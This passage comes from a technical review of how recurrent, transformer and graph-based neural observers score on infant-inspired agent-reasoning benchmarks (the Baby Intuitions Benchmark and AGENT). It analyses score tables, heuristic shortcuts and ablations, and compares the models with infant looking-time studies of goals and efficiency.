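All three models find efficient paths very well, but the two recurrent models do poorly when they have to account for an agent's inefficiency. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the models over-generalised, predicting efficient movement even from agents that had only taken detours.

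This describes Video-RNN well, since its 50.1% shows no effect of the agent's history. The history probably had a small effect on BC-RNN's predictions. Gandhi and colleagues generated 1,000 episodes for each family of tasks, and even with a third of that number, guessing would rarely produce a score as high as BC-RNN's 56.5%. But if BC-RNN distinguished the two histories in some pairs and guessed in the rest, it distinguished them in only about 13% of pairs. BC-MLP did better than either recurrent model, so processing the agent's movements in order gave no advantage here.

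### The nearer-object heuristic

On the preference task, the two recurrent models predicted in about 70% of trials that the agent would go to the nearer object. Gandhi and colleagues had placed the objects so that the preferred one was not consistently nearer or farther. Always predicting the nearer object would therefore be correct about half the time, and both models scored roughly that.

BC-MLP, the model mentioned earlier, scored 26.3%, well below chance, because it had learned where the agent used to go rather than which object the agent chose. When the objects swapped positions at test, it predicted that the agent would go to the wrong one. The recurrent models' scores look better only because their errors were not all in the same direction.

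The nearer-object heuristic also explains the multi-agent scores. A model that predicts that an agent will choose the nearer object makes the same prediction for the familiar agent and the newcomer, so one agent's choice can't be more surprising than the other's. The scores near 50% therefore don't show whether a recurrent encoder could track two agents' preferences separately, because the models hadn't learned the first agent's preference.

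A similar shortcut could produce the scores of 74% to 82% on the inaccessible-goal task, so they may not show partial success. Both clips in a pair show the agent going to the object it likes less. In one clip, walls enclose the preferred object, and in the other, both objects are within reach. An observer that ignores preferences and always expects a move to the nearest reachable object predicts the first clip correctly every time. It gets the second clip wrong whenever the preferred object is nearer, which is about half the time, and those pairs count as successes. In the remaining pairs it predicts both clips correctly, so small differences in error decide the result, and it should get about half of them right. Its overall score would be about 75%.

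The models may not follow this rule exactly. Video-RNN often predicted that the agent would head for the enclosed object, so it had not fully learned that walls block the agent. But the calculation shows that a score of 75% on this task is no evidence that a model represents the agent's preferences.

On the instrumental-action tasks, the models mostly expected the agent to go straight to its goal. This expectation works almost perfectly when there is no barrier and badly when the agent must first fetch a key. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the training data encouraged it. In the background episodes, the barrier encloses the agent, and the short walks to the key and the lock take up few frames compared with the barrier's disappearance and the walk to the object. In the test, the barrier encloses the goal instead, and the agent must walk much farther to reach the key and the lock.

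A single rule, to take the shortest path to the nearest object, accounts for most of the recurrent models' scores. The rule requires only the current frame. Most of the background training could also be solved from the current frame, so it's not surprising that the models learned to rely on it.

### New objects and 3D videos

Gandhi and colleagues tested Video-RNN again with agents and objects whose appearance it had not seen in training. It scored 47.8% on the irrational-agent task, still consistent with guessing, and 98.5% on path control. Its preference for short paths therefore didn't depend on familiar shapes. They describe the overall fall in scores as slight. That is fair for most tasks, but the score for inaccessible goals fell from 74.0% to 61.7%.

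Gandhi and colleagues also trained and tested a version on 3D videos that show the same kinds of scenes at an angle. It scored 50.0% on the irrational-agent task. This is weak evidence that the model can't represent rationality, because it also scored only 66.3% on path control and 75.4% on time control. A model that often can't tell an efficient path from a detour is unlikely to identify which agents take detours. The researchers attribute the general decline in scores to the difficulty of predicting movement in depth from pixels, which is a problem of vision rather than of reasoning about agents.

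### Did longer clips defeat the LSTM?

Both recurrent models had learned the preference task in background training but failed the test version. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that clip length might be the cause. In training, the two objects are right next to the agent, so the familiarisation clips are short. In the test, the agent crosses the grid to reach its choice, so the clips are longer, and the LSTM may have trouble extracting a preference from them.

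The success in training shows that these encoders can use a preference shown in short clips to make a prediction. But sequence length alone is unlikely to be the obstacle. BC-RNN receives at most 30 steps per trial. ToMnet's episodes lasted up to 31 steps, and its LSTM could learn from one full episode whether an agent would travel further for a favourite object or take the nearest one.

The difference may come from how the models were trained. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on agents that walked across the grid to objects of their choice, then tested it on new agents of the same kind. Gandhi and colleagues' models never had to learn a preference from a long walk in their background training. Their explanation is plausible if it means that the LSTM failed on clips longer than those from which it had learned to infer preferences, but less plausible if it means that an LSTM can't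 handle clips of this length.

The explanation offered for the preference failure works less well for the irrational-agent task. The single-object training episodes already include walks across the grid, so the training data did contain longer familiarisation clips. It did not contain any inefficient agents, or any clips in which an agent's efficiency helped to predict what it did next. One could separate these explanations by training the same LSTM twice, once with distant objects in the preference episodes and once with some inefficient agents. If the second change raised the irrational-agent score and the first did not, the lack of inefficient agents in the training data would be the better explanation.

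### The AGENT benchmark

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, tested another descendant of ToMnet on 3D animations of an agent that walks, jumps and climbs to reach objects. Their benchmark has four scenarios:

- **Goal preferences:** the agent should go to the object it chose before.
- **Action efficiency:** the agent should take a cheaper route when an obstacle goes away or changes.
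- **Unobserved constraints:** if the agent takes a curved path behind a screen, there should turn out to be an obstacle there.
- **Cost-reward trade-offs:** the agent should choose the object for which it was willing to overcome harder obstacles.

The neural observer, ToMnet-G, represents each scene as a graph whose nodes are the agent, the objects and the obstacles. Like ToMnet, it summarises the familiarisation videos in a vector and combines this with the start of the test scene, but it predicts the agent's entire path. The further the real path is from the predicted one, the higher its surprise score. The main paper leaves the encoder's details to a supplement, so its results are best taken as evidence about ToMnet's general approach rather than about LSTMs specifically.

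Shu and colleagues compared it with BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge), which infers what the agent wants and how much effort its movements take. BIPaCK rebuilds the scene in a physics engine, uses a planner to find the best path under different assumptions about the agent, and gives more weight to assumptions whose paths resemble what the agent did. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model found the surprising video more surprising. Chance is 50%, and a single human observer scored 91% overall.

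| Training | ToMnet-G, all scenarios | BIPaCK, all scenarios | ToMnet-G, action efficiency | BIPaCK, action efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every type of trial | 90 | 96 | 98 | 97 |
| All but the tested type, within one scenario | 65 | 94 | 66 | 97 |
| All but the tested scenario | 71 | 94 | 65 | 95 |

ToMnet-G matches people on the types of trial it trained on, but it does much worse on new types. In one type of efficiency trial, the surprising video shows the agent passing straight through a wall. ToMnet-G scored 100% on these trials when its training included them and 5% when it didn't. It had apparently learned that agents take nearly straight paths, but not that walls stop them.

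The preference scores suggest the same kind of shortcut as on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. In two of the four types of preference trial, the preferred object is also easier to reach, and ToMnet-G scored 100% on both. In the other two, both objects take equal effort to reach, so only the agent's earlier choices show which one it prefers. ToMnet-G scored 57% and 67% on these, even though it had trained on both types. With an average of about 37 test pairs per type, the 57% is indistinguishable from guessing. Shu and colleagues also conclude that the network used the obstacle's difficulty as a cue instead of reasoning about the agent's preferences.

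The comparison favours BIPaCK because it starts with a planner and a physics engine, while ToMnet-G has to learn everything from 1,920 training trials. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, in contrast, has 28,000 episodes, and Shu and colleagues say that training from scratch on their dataset alone will not work. BIPaCK also made mistakes, sometimes predicting that an agent would walk around a low wall that it actually jumped over, because the model had misjudged the effort of jumping. The results show that ToMnet-G generalised poorly from a small dataset, but not that a larger network trained on more data would too.

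Nobody seems to have replicated these results, at least in the first few years. Bortoletto and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had tried to reimplement the method and found it extremely difficult without the code, and that no other paper had yet evaluated a model on AGENT. AGENT also has no irrational agents, so it can't test whether an observer would stop expecting efficiency from an agent that keeps taking detours.

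### Recurrent observers since 2021

The baselines are several years old and were small even for their time. There appear to be no published tests from 2025 or 2026 of recurrent observers on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, or of state-space observers, which use a newer kind of network that also carries a running memory but can process long sequences more efficiently. The latest recurrent result seems to be from 2024, when Bortoletto and colleagues replaced the transformer in their graph-based model with an LSTM, and the modified model scored 52.4% on the irrational-agent task.

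More recent work following ToMnet uses transformers and different tests. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) use three transformer encoders to infer the preferences and beliefs of simulated pedestrians choosing among 24 destinations. They assume that every pedestrian takes a nearly shortest path, with some noise, because strongly irrational routes would break the link between what a pedestrian intends and what it does. This assumption is reasonable for inferring destinations, but the simulation therefore can't show whether an observer recognises an irrational agent.

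## Tests of transformer encoders

If the LSTM caused the recurrent observers' failure on irrational agents, an observer that uses attention instead might succeed. Researchers have tested two transformer observers in enough detail to check this, and the results conflict. A video transformer scored 34.1% on the irrational-agent task, well below chance. IRENE, which applies a transformer to graphs of the scene, scored 85.7%.

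### The video transformer

Hein and Diepold built their observer to work directly on the benchmark's videos. Attention compares items in pairs, so its cost rises steeply with the length of the input. Researchers usually train video transformers on clips of 7 to 10 seconds, but an episode of the benchmark can last two minutes. The model copes by discarding most of every past frame:

1. A convolutional network turns each frame into a 21-by-21 grid of patches. Each patch is a list of 32 numbers, two of which give its position.
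2. For each frame of the familiarisation trials, the model keeps the three patches that changed most since the previous frame and drops the other 438.
3. The first frame of the test trial attends to the patches kept from each familiarisation trial. This is cross-attention, in which the items of one sequence (here the test frame) take weighted mixtures of the items of another. The model averages the results over the trials.
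4. A self-attention block mixes information between the patches of the test frame. A second cross-attention block then adds what the agent has done so far in the test trial, again with three patches per frame.
5. The model outputs a map of where the agent will be next and a picture of the whole next frame.

Step 4 lets the model use the start of a detour to predict the rest, which Gandhi and colleagues' action-predicting baselines could not do. The model also uses the test scene when it searches the past, whereas the baselines compress the past into a vector without using the test scene.

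The training loss has one term for each of the two outputs. The first is a cross-entropy on the agent's position, weighted to compensate for how few patches contain an agent. The second is the squared error of the predicted frame. Hein and Diepold added the second term because a transformer may not keep track of what agents look like unless the loss depends on it, and they found it improved performance on tasks such as preference. At test time, only the position error counts as surprise.

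They trained five networks from different random starting weights. These are the average scores, calculated with the highest error in each trial and with the average error:

| Test task | Highest error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Multi-agent | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| Inaccessible goal | 85.5 | 89.8 |
| Efficient action: path control | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Efficient action: time control | 99.7 | 99.8 |
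| Efficient action: irrational agent | 34.1 | 29.5 |
| Instrumental action: no barrier | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| Instrumental action: barrier not in the way | 91.9 | 96.9 |
| Instrumental action: barrier blocks the goal | 64.2 | 82.1 |

Hein and Diepold give these percentages with deviations of ±0.1 for the irrational-agent and blocking-barrier tasks and ±0.0 for the other seven. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold, 2023), a later version of the paper, describes these as standard deviations over the five networks but gives no unit. They are almost certainly fractions. If they were percentage points, ±0.0 would mean that five separately trained networks got practically the same number of pairs right on seven different tasks, since one pair in a test of 1,000 is worth 0.1 points. As a fraction, ±0.1 is between 5 and 15 percentage points.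 The average on the irrational-agent task is probably still below 50%, but individual networks may have scored anywhere from the twenties to the forties.

### What a score below 50 means

A score of 34.1% on the irrational-agent task means that in about two-thirds of the pairs, the network predicted the detour less accurately when the agent had always taken detours than when it had always been efficient. The agent's history therefore affected the predictions, but in the wrong direction. Reversing all the network's answers would give a score of 65.9%, or 70.5% when scored by average error.

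But the effect was small. Hein and Diepold found that the average surprise and the activations in the network's higher layers were almost the same after both histories. They attribute the slightly larger error for inefficient agents to the lack of such agents in training, which probably made the network's predictions less certain.

A small effect can produce a very low score because the scoring ignores the size of the gap between the two errors. Suppose the error averages 0.30 after an efficient history and 0.31 after an inefficient one, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.02 across pairs. If the gaps are normally distributed, the network will get about 69% of the pairs wrong and score 31%, although its predictions hardly differ between the two histories.

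This model may have missed the agent's efficiency for a simpler reason. The two histories differ only in a fixed barrier, which step 2 mostly discards because it doesn't change from frame to frame. Hein and Diepold (2023) argue that keeping more than three patches would be unlikely to help much, because little in these scenes moves except the agent. That is reasonable for the preference task, but on the irrational-agent task the observer needs information about the barrier.

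The network probably received some information about the barrier, since a patch can also reflect its immediate surroundings and the agent walks close to the barrier. The score is also too far from 50% for the network's inputs to have been identical for the two histories. Even so, the result is weak evidence about what attention could do with a full view of the past.

### Preferences and newcomers

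The video transformer did much better on the preference task than the recurrent baselines, which scored about 48%. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the transformer has about 772,000 trainable parameters, fewer than the two action-predicting baselines, which have about 926,000 and 986,000.

To find what the network relied on, Hein and Diepold removed the patches of a familiarisation trial one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the result. In 52.6% of cases, the most important patch came from the last two frames, where the agent arrives at its chosen object. In many of the others, it showed the agent's first step. The network also did almost as well with one familiarisation trial as with all eight. This makes sense because the agent's preference never varies, but it suggests that the network was finding one informative moment rather than accumulating evidence over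 trials.

The 85.5% on the inaccessible-goal task also looks like real progress, because always predicting a move to the nearest reachable object would score about 75%. The predictions were still fairly uncertain, though. Hein and Diepold measured their entropy, which is 0 when a prediction is completely certain and rises as it spreads over more positions. In the last frame, entropy averaged 1.10 when walls enclosed the preferred object and 1.47 when both objects were within reach, compared with 0.58 in trials with a single object.

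On the multi-agent task, the network scored at chance. When a newcomer replaced the familiar agent, the network's predicted next frame showed the familiar agent in the newcomer's place in 27.9% of cases, even though the newcomer was visible in the input. Background training gave the network little reason to distinguish between agents, because both agents in the multi-agent training episodes go to the same single object. But this error can't fully explain the chance score, since the network didn't make it in the remaining 72.1% of cases and the score depends only on predicted positions.

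Shortcuts may also partly explain its better scores on instrumental actions. In the background episodes the key is always next to the agent, so the agent's first step leads to the key. In the test episodes the key is usually far away, but in 47% of cases the network still gave some weight to the key's position as the agent's first step. The network also tended to predict that the barrier would vanish near the end of the trial, whether or not the agent had used the key.

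### IRENE

Bortoletto and colleagues' Intuitive Reasoning Network (IRENE) avoids the problem of vision by using the benchmark's data files to turn each sampled frame into a graph. Each node represents an entity and records its type, position, colour and shape. The edges record *local* spatial relations between entities in neighbouring squares, such as "directly above", and *remote* ones at any distance, such as "somewhere to the left". Two further relations record whether entities are adjacent and whether they share a row or column.

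A graph neural network then updates each node with information from the nodes linked to it, using separate weights for each kind of relation. After two rounds, it averages all the nodes into one vector for the frame. IRENE joins this vector to the agent's action, and its six-layer transformer summarises each familiarisation trial from the resulting sequence. A feed-forward network predicts the agent's next position from the average of the eight trial summaries and the graph vector of the current test frame.

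The table shows IRENE's scores, averaged over three runs, and the scores after Bortoletto and colleagues replaced one part of the model. In the second column, an LSTM replaces the transformer. In the third, the transformer stays, but GCN (graph convolutional network) layers replace IRENE's usual GraphSAGE layers. GraphSAGE layers learn how to combine the information from a node's neighbours, while GCN layers use a fixed averaging rule.

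| Test task | IRENE | With an LSTM | With GCN layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 48.5 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Multi-agent | 74.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Inaccessible goal | 85.8 | 84.8 | 58.1 |
| Efficient action: path control | 98.1 | 97.3 | 94.7 |
| Efficient action: time control | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.5 |
| Efficient action: irrational agent | 85.7 | 52.4 | 89.3 |
| Instrumental action: no barrier | 78.4 | 78.5 | 64.6 |
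| Instrumental action: barrier not in the way | 52.4 | 53.3 | 52.1 |
| Instrumental action: barrier blocks the goal | 83.5 | 83.2 | 48.0 |

Bortoletto and colleagues give the multi-agent score as 74.9 in their main results and appendix, but as 79.4 in the main text's table of ablations (experiments that replace or remove a part of the model). The lower figure is probably the intended one, because it matches their claim of a 48.9% improvement over the previous best score of 50.3. The reported error on the 74.9 is ±0.0, which must be in percentage points rather than fractions, since other errors in the same appendix are as large as 2.6. Such close agreement between three separately trained networks would be surprising, and the 4.5-point discrepancy between tables suggests that the scores may vary more than the reported errors imply.

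The scores also depend on the error measure. Using the average error instead of the highest lowers the multi-agent score to 63.6%, but the irrational-agent score only to 81.2%.

Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that IRENE can tie preferences to specific agents. This is hard to reconcile with its score of 48.5% on the preference task, because an observer must learn what an agent prefers before it can tie that preference to the agent. The familiarisation trials might explain the discrepancy. In the preference task, each object stays in a similar place throughout, so the agent could be choosing either the object or its location. In the multi-agent task, the objects move around, which makes the preference clearer.

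But IRENE could also pass the multi-agent task without representing preferences. The two clips in each pair show different agents, and the agent's colour and shape are part of the graph. If an unfamiliar agent changes the predictions consistently, for any reason, the score will differ from 50%. A version of IRENE restricted to local relations scored 98.2% on the multi-agent task but 49.8% on preference, which supports this explanation. A useful test would be to show IRENE the multi-agent familiarisation trials and then have the same agent go to either object, but nobody seems to have published one.

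### Replacing the transformer with an LSTM

The encoder swap is the most direct comparison of recurrent and transformer encoders on this benchmark, because the two versions use the same graphs, graph network and training episodes. With the LSTM, the irrational-agent score drops by 33 points and the multi-agent score by 25, both to around chance. None of the other seven scores changes by more than one point.

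Bortoletto and colleagues suggest that the transformer overcomes the LSTM's limitations because attention doesn't process the clip step by step. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that the transformer accounted for the difference in performance in this network. They don't report the LSTM's size or whether they tuned it, and they chose IRENE's own settings without an exhaustive search. An LSTM may do worse in a network whose other settings suit a transformer.

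An observer can do well on most of the other seven tasks from the current frame alone, and the preference score was already at chance. An LSTM that passed on nothing useful about the past could therefore have produced much the same scores, so their stability doesn't show that the LSTM version was well trained. We can't tell from the swap whether the LSTM captured other things about the agent and missed its efficiency, or captured almost nothing. Testing IRENE with no context vector, and with a simple average of past moments in place of the transformer, would help to separate these possibilities.

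The second control matters because attention doesn't seem to be necessary for a score above chance. BC-MLP, the feed-forward baseline, scored 73.8% with no attention and no record of the order of events. Like the transformer, it can combine information from different moments directly, without carrying it through a step-by-step memory, which fits Bortoletto and colleagues' explanation.

Limited memory can't be the whole problem, though. The barrier appears in every frame of the efficient history, including the last, so an LSTM could detect it without remembering anything for long. The encoders may differ mainly in how they respond to a kind of history that neither was trained on.

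Replacing GraphSAGE with GCN layers reduces the multi-agent score to chance, so in this design a good score there depends on both the transformer and GraphSAGE. The irrational-agent score rises slightly, to 89.3%, while the scores on several tasks with barriers drop sharply. A network that handles barriers less well should be worse at judging whether a detour around one was necessary, so the irrational-agent score may depend on something simpler than that judgement.

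### Attention or graph input?

The irrational-agent scores form a rough two-by-two comparison of encoder and input:

| Input | LSTM encoder | Transformer encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Video frames | 56.5 (BC-RNN), 50.1 (Video-RNN) | 34.1 (video transformer) |
| Scene graphs | 52.4 (IRENE with an LSTM) | 85.7 (IRENE) |

Neither attention nor graph input was enough by itself. The video transformer has attention but scored below chance, and the LSTM version of IRENE has graphs but scored close to 50%. An observer does not need both, however, since BC-MLP succeeded with neither.

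Only the bottom row is a controlled comparison, and it gives good reason to attribute most of the 33-point difference to the transformer when the input is a graph. The right-hand column is much harder to interpret. IRENE, unlike the video transformer, receives the agent's actions. Its graphs also include the barrier in every past frame, while the video transformer mostly discards the barrier. The two models measure surprise with different errors, and the test sets differ slightly, with 890 irrational-agent episodes in one study and 1,000 in the other.

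Graph input may therefore have helped only because it kept the barrier visible. If so, a video transformer that retained every patch should do considerably better without a graph. Hein and Diepold had too little computer memory to try this, but memory is unlikely to be much of an obstacle on current hardware.

The order of the two transformers reverses on the preference task, where the video transformer scores 80.8% and IRENE scores 48.5%. Two features of the video transformer may explain its higher score. First, its test frame attends directly to the past, so the network can look up what happened near an object that is now in view. IRENE has to compress the past into one vector before combining it with the test scene, and that vector may not record which object the agent chose. Second, the video transformer was also trained to reconstruct each frame, which rewards it for keeping track of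 shapes and colours. There seems to be no published test of which feature matters more, or of whether one network could combine the strengths of both models.

### Which training episodes matter

Bortoletto and colleagues also trained IRENE on every combination of the four kinds of background episode. None of them contains an irrational agent, but the irrational-agent score varied from 49.1% to 88.2%. It depended heavily on whether the training included the preference episodes:

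| Other training episodes | Without preference episodes | With preference episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.7 |
| Single object | 66.7 | 88.2 |
| Multiple agents | 49.1 | 77.3 |
| Instrumental action | 53.3 | 76.0 |
| Single object, multiple agents | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| Single object, instrumental action | 64.0 | 81.3 |
| Multiple agents, instrumental action | 51.1 | 71.1 |
| All three | 63.9 | 85.7 |

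Adding the preference episodes raised the score by between 15 and 28 points in every row where a comparison is possible. The extra data could explain part of this, since there were about 8,000 preference episodes, but adding the 8,000 single-object episodes helped less. When added to the multiple-agent episodes, preference episodes brought the score to 77.3% and single-object episodes to 70.0%. When added to the instrumental-action episodes, they brought it to 76.0% and 64.0% respectively, and when added to both kinds together, to 71.1% and 63.9%.

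The training tasks may explain this. Only in the preference episodes does the agent choose between two objects, and a model can't predict that choice without the agent's past behavior. These episodes may have taught IRENE to use the context vector in its predictions, so that the vector also affected them when the history was of a new kind. The episodes didn't teach it to predict preferences in the test, where its preference score stayed between 46.5% and 49.9% for every combination.

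Training on preference episodes alone was not enough. IRENE then scored 49.2% on path control, so it hadn't learned that agents take short paths and had no basis for treating a detour as unexpected. A good irrational-agent score seems to require both an expectation of efficient movement and some training in using what happened earlier. Training on preference and single-object episodes together gave the highest score, 88.2%, slightly above that of the full training set.

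The multi-agent score is more erratic. It exceeded 56% for only three of the fifteen combinations. Preference and multiple-agent episodes together gave 80.4%. Adding the instrumental-action episodes lowered the score to 51.4%, and then adding the single-object episodes raised it to 74.9%.

Bortoletto and colleagues' scores contradict their explanation of the first result, which is that the preference episodes taught IRENE how agents move around the grid. In the preference episodes the objects are right beside the agent, and IRENE scored 49.2% on path control after training on those episodes alone, compared with 97.3% after training on the multiple-agent episodes alone. A score that changes this much when unrelated episodes are added to the training is poor evidence of a stable ability to distinguish between agents.

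### Later models

*An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) presents a third transformer, which predicts the next video frame from the earlier frames of the test trial and one randomly chosen familiarisation trial. Li and colleagues trained it on the background episodes of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark and twelve new kinds of episode, some of which show objects that move only when a spinner hits them. They report that it outperformed earlier data-driven models on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, with the clearest gains over the recurrent models on the preference and inaccessible-goal tasks, but they did not compare it with IRENE. It did less well on their own eight tasks, which involve helping, hindering, imitation and false beliefs.

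There appear to be no published scores on the irrational-agent task for any model from 2025 or 2026, including vision-language models. The closest recent work is *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, for which Treger and Ullman (2025) trained a transformer on sequences of simple pictures. In each sequence, an actor moves to one of two objects. Animate actors, such as people, follow the object when it changes place, while inanimate ones, such as suitcases, return to the same location.

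In one experiment, the pictures showed how an actor behaved and then showed the same actor with two new objects, so a network could work out the kind of actor from a single example. With actors it hadn't seen in training, the transformer reached only 65% accuracy, where chance is 50%. In a second version of the experiment, each actor was labeled as animate or inanimate, and the transformer reached perfect accuracy after a few passes through the data. The labels carried no information about how either kind of actor behaves, so the transformer could easily learn this. It had difficulty inferring an actor's kind from its behavior. Each training set had only 640 examples, so a transformer with more data might learn to do this as well.

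Treger and Ullman also compared advanced vision-language models with people on a task that involves predicting the behaviour of animate and inanimate actors, and report limitations in the models. Their task concerns goals rather than efficiency. Testing such models on irrational agents would require a different measure of surprise, because a model that answers in words doesn't give a prediction error for every frame. One could show it each history separately, ask how likely the detour is, and compare the two answers.

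## How human infants respond to the same displays

Gandhi and colleagues based the benchmark's correct answers on research with infants. They treated a detour as surprising from a rational agent but not from an irrational one because infants had seemed to respond this way to similar animations. The evidence from infants about inefficient agents is less clear than this scoring suggests. When researchers later showed infants clips from the benchmark itself, the infants responded as predicted on only two of six tasks.

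### Looking time as a measure of surprise

The violation-of-expectation method relies on infants' natural tendency to look longer at events that violate their expectations than at events that confirm them (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016). Many experiments first repeat one kind of event until the infant loses interest, a process called habituation. In a typical procedure, a trial ends once the infant has looked away for two consecutive seconds. The test begins when looking time over the last three trials has fallen to less than half of what it was over the first three.

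Infants may look longer for reasons other than surprise, such as liking fast movement. Researchers therefore need a control group that sees the same movements in a setting where those movements should not be surprising.

### The jumping circle

The irrational-agent task comes from an experiment by Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), reported in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. Twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. The researchers then removed the obstacle and showed two test clips. In one, the small circle made the same jump with nothing in its way, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had seen it many times and the straight path was new.

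A control group saw the same jumps with the obstacle out of the way, so the jumps were unnecessary from the start. These infants showed no particular expectation at test. Gandhi and colleagues based their irrational agent on this finding.

Researchers disagree about whether infants must attribute intentions to the circle to respond this way. Premack and Premack called the data interesting but rejected the interpretation. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) argues that infants may first explain actions by their goals, without attributing mental states.

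### Six-month-olds and inefficient agents

Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, ran three experiments with 20 infants each. Two papers from the group behind the benchmark describe the findings differently. Gandhi and colleagues cite them as evidence that infants form no expectations about an agent that has been inefficient from the start, while Stojnić and colleagues cite them as evidence that infants are surprised when such an agent stays inefficient. The original paper contains a result of each kind.

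In the first experiment, a red ball with eyes and a smile moved toward a blue cone until a grey barrier dropped between them. The ball then backed up and jumped over the barrier. During habituation the barriers were 3, 5 or 6 units high, and the ball always cleared them by 3.5 units. At test the barrier was only 1 unit high, and the ball either made a low jump that cleared it by the same margin or repeated the highest jump from habituation. In the second experiment the barrier always landed beyond the cone, so every jump was unnecessary. The third experiment combined the unnecessary jumps from the second with the test clips from the first, so the ball faced an obstacle for the first time at test.

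| Experiment | Past jumps | Barrier at test | Looking at high jump | Looking at low jump | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Necessary | In the way | 16.2 s | 11.4 s | .005 |
| 2 | Unnecessary | Beyond the goal | 11.2 s | 12.8 s | .637 |
| 3 | Unnecessary | In the way | 12.5 s | 10.2 s | .009 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if infants had no real preference, and researchers usually treat values below .05 as evidence of a preference. Gandhi and colleagues' description fits the second experiment, in which the obstacle had not changed and infants showed no expectation about a previously inefficient agent. Stojnić and colleagues' description fits the third, in which a new obstacle blocked the agent's way and infants expected the agent to be efficient. Gandhi and colleagues therefore left out the third experiment's result, which is the paper's more distinctive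 finding.

The second experiment is also fairly weak evidence that infants had no expectation. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% less looking at the high jump to about 26% more, which includes the third experiment's estimate of about 21% more. Both of its test clips showed unnecessary jumps, and neither showed a straight path, so infants might have found both surprising. The 1995 control group is better evidence on this point because one of its test clips showed the straight path.

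For the irrational-agent task, the most useful comparison is between the first and third experiments, because the test clips are identical and only the agent's history differs. Liu and Spelke found no reliable difference in how strongly the two groups preferred to look at the high jump (p = .350). They suggest that infants hold an "overhypothesis", a general assumption that agents minimise the effort of their actions. Infants may suspend this assumption in a setting where they have seen an agent waste effort, but return to it when the setting changes.

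Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program carries its estimate of an agent's efficiency into every new scene, so it would start the test with a low estimate for an agent with a history of needless jumps. The six-month-olds behaved more like an observer with a very strong prior, or one that estimates efficiency separately for each setting.

### Eleven-month-olds and the benchmark's own clips

Stojnić and colleagues tested 11-month-olds over Zoom. Caretakers kept their eyes closed, and the experimenter timed the infants' looking without knowing which clip was playing. Each infant saw both test clips. The final frame of each clip stayed on screen for up to 60 seconds, or until the infant looked away for two seconds.

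The first experiment had 26 infants and two tasks, with 24 sessions per task. Infants looked longer when an agent switched to a different object (p = .040) and when an efficient agent took an inefficient path (p = .016). The paper gives the second result as F(1, 23) = 2.60, which would give a p-value of about .12. A *t* of 2.60 would give .016, so the 2.60 is probably a *t* statistic mislabeled as an F.

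The second experiment was preregistered, meaning its design and analysis plan were published before the data were collected. It included 58 infants and 288 sessions, and 32 of the infants completed all six tasks.

| Task | Sessions | Comparison | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 48 | Agent goes to the other object or its usual one | .049 |
| Multi-agent | 49 | Familiar agent or newcomer goes to the other object | .071 |
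| Inaccessible goal | 47 | Agent switches objects when its usual one is open or enclosed | .891 |
| Efficient agent | 47 | Efficient agent takes an inefficient or efficient path | .008 |
| Inefficient agent | 49 | Inefficient agent takes an inefficient or efficient path | .119 |
| Instrumental action | 48 | Agent goes to an unneeded key or straight to its goal | .853 |

The efficient-agent result is the strongest of these. Stojnić and colleagues had matched the lengths of the two test clips, so clip length can't explain why infants looked longer at one of them. The result also shows that infants can make sense of the benchmark's view from above, in which walls block the agent's movement but apparently not its view of the object. The goal-directed result only just passes the usual significance threshold, which is weak evidence in a set of six tests, but it repeats a finding from the first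 experiment.

On the multi-agent task, infants tended to look longer at the outcome labelled "expected", in which the new agent goes to the object that the familiar agent hadn't chosen. Stojnić and colleagues think the infants may just have been interested in the new agent's shape, which appeared only in that clip. Earlier studies avoided this problem by showing the new agent in both outcomes. IRENE's score on the machine version of the task has the same weakness.

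The other failures may also have little to do with reasoning about agents. In the inaccessible-goal task, the walls moved between familiarisation and test, so infants may have thought the agent was in a new place and not expected its preference to carry over. In the instrumental-action task, they had no experience of the key and may not have understood that it removed the barrier, whereas infants in earlier tool-use studies already knew how the tool worked or had a chance to try it. Testing over Zoom may have added some noise, but it can pick up subtle distinctions. In *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, infants' looking preferences online depended on whether characters had true or false beliefs about where a toy was.

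Stojnić and colleagues claim more about inefficient agents than their data support. They report no reliable difference on the inefficient-agent task, but later write that infants expect efficient action from previously inefficient agents too. They infer this from the lack of a significant difference between responses on this task and the efficient-agent task (p = .484), which doesn't show that infants had the same expectation in both. Stojnić and colleagues also suggest, more cautiously, that the changes to the obstacles may have prompted an expectation of efficiency weakly, or only in some infants. This explanation fits Liu and Spelke's third experiment, but so far it is only a plausible guess.

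### How the networks compared with infants

Stojnić and colleagues gave the infants' clips to five trained copies of each of the three baseline networks. Because prediction errors and looking times are on different scales, they standardised both by expressing each value as the number of standard deviations from its task's average. They then measured the gap between infants and each network across the six tasks, using the average standardised response to the unexpected outcome.

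The gap from the infants' results was 0.297 for Video-RNN, 0.319 for BC-RNN and 0.492 for BC-MLP. A hypothetical observer with no expectations on any task had a gap of 0.143, so it was closer to the infants than any of the networks were.

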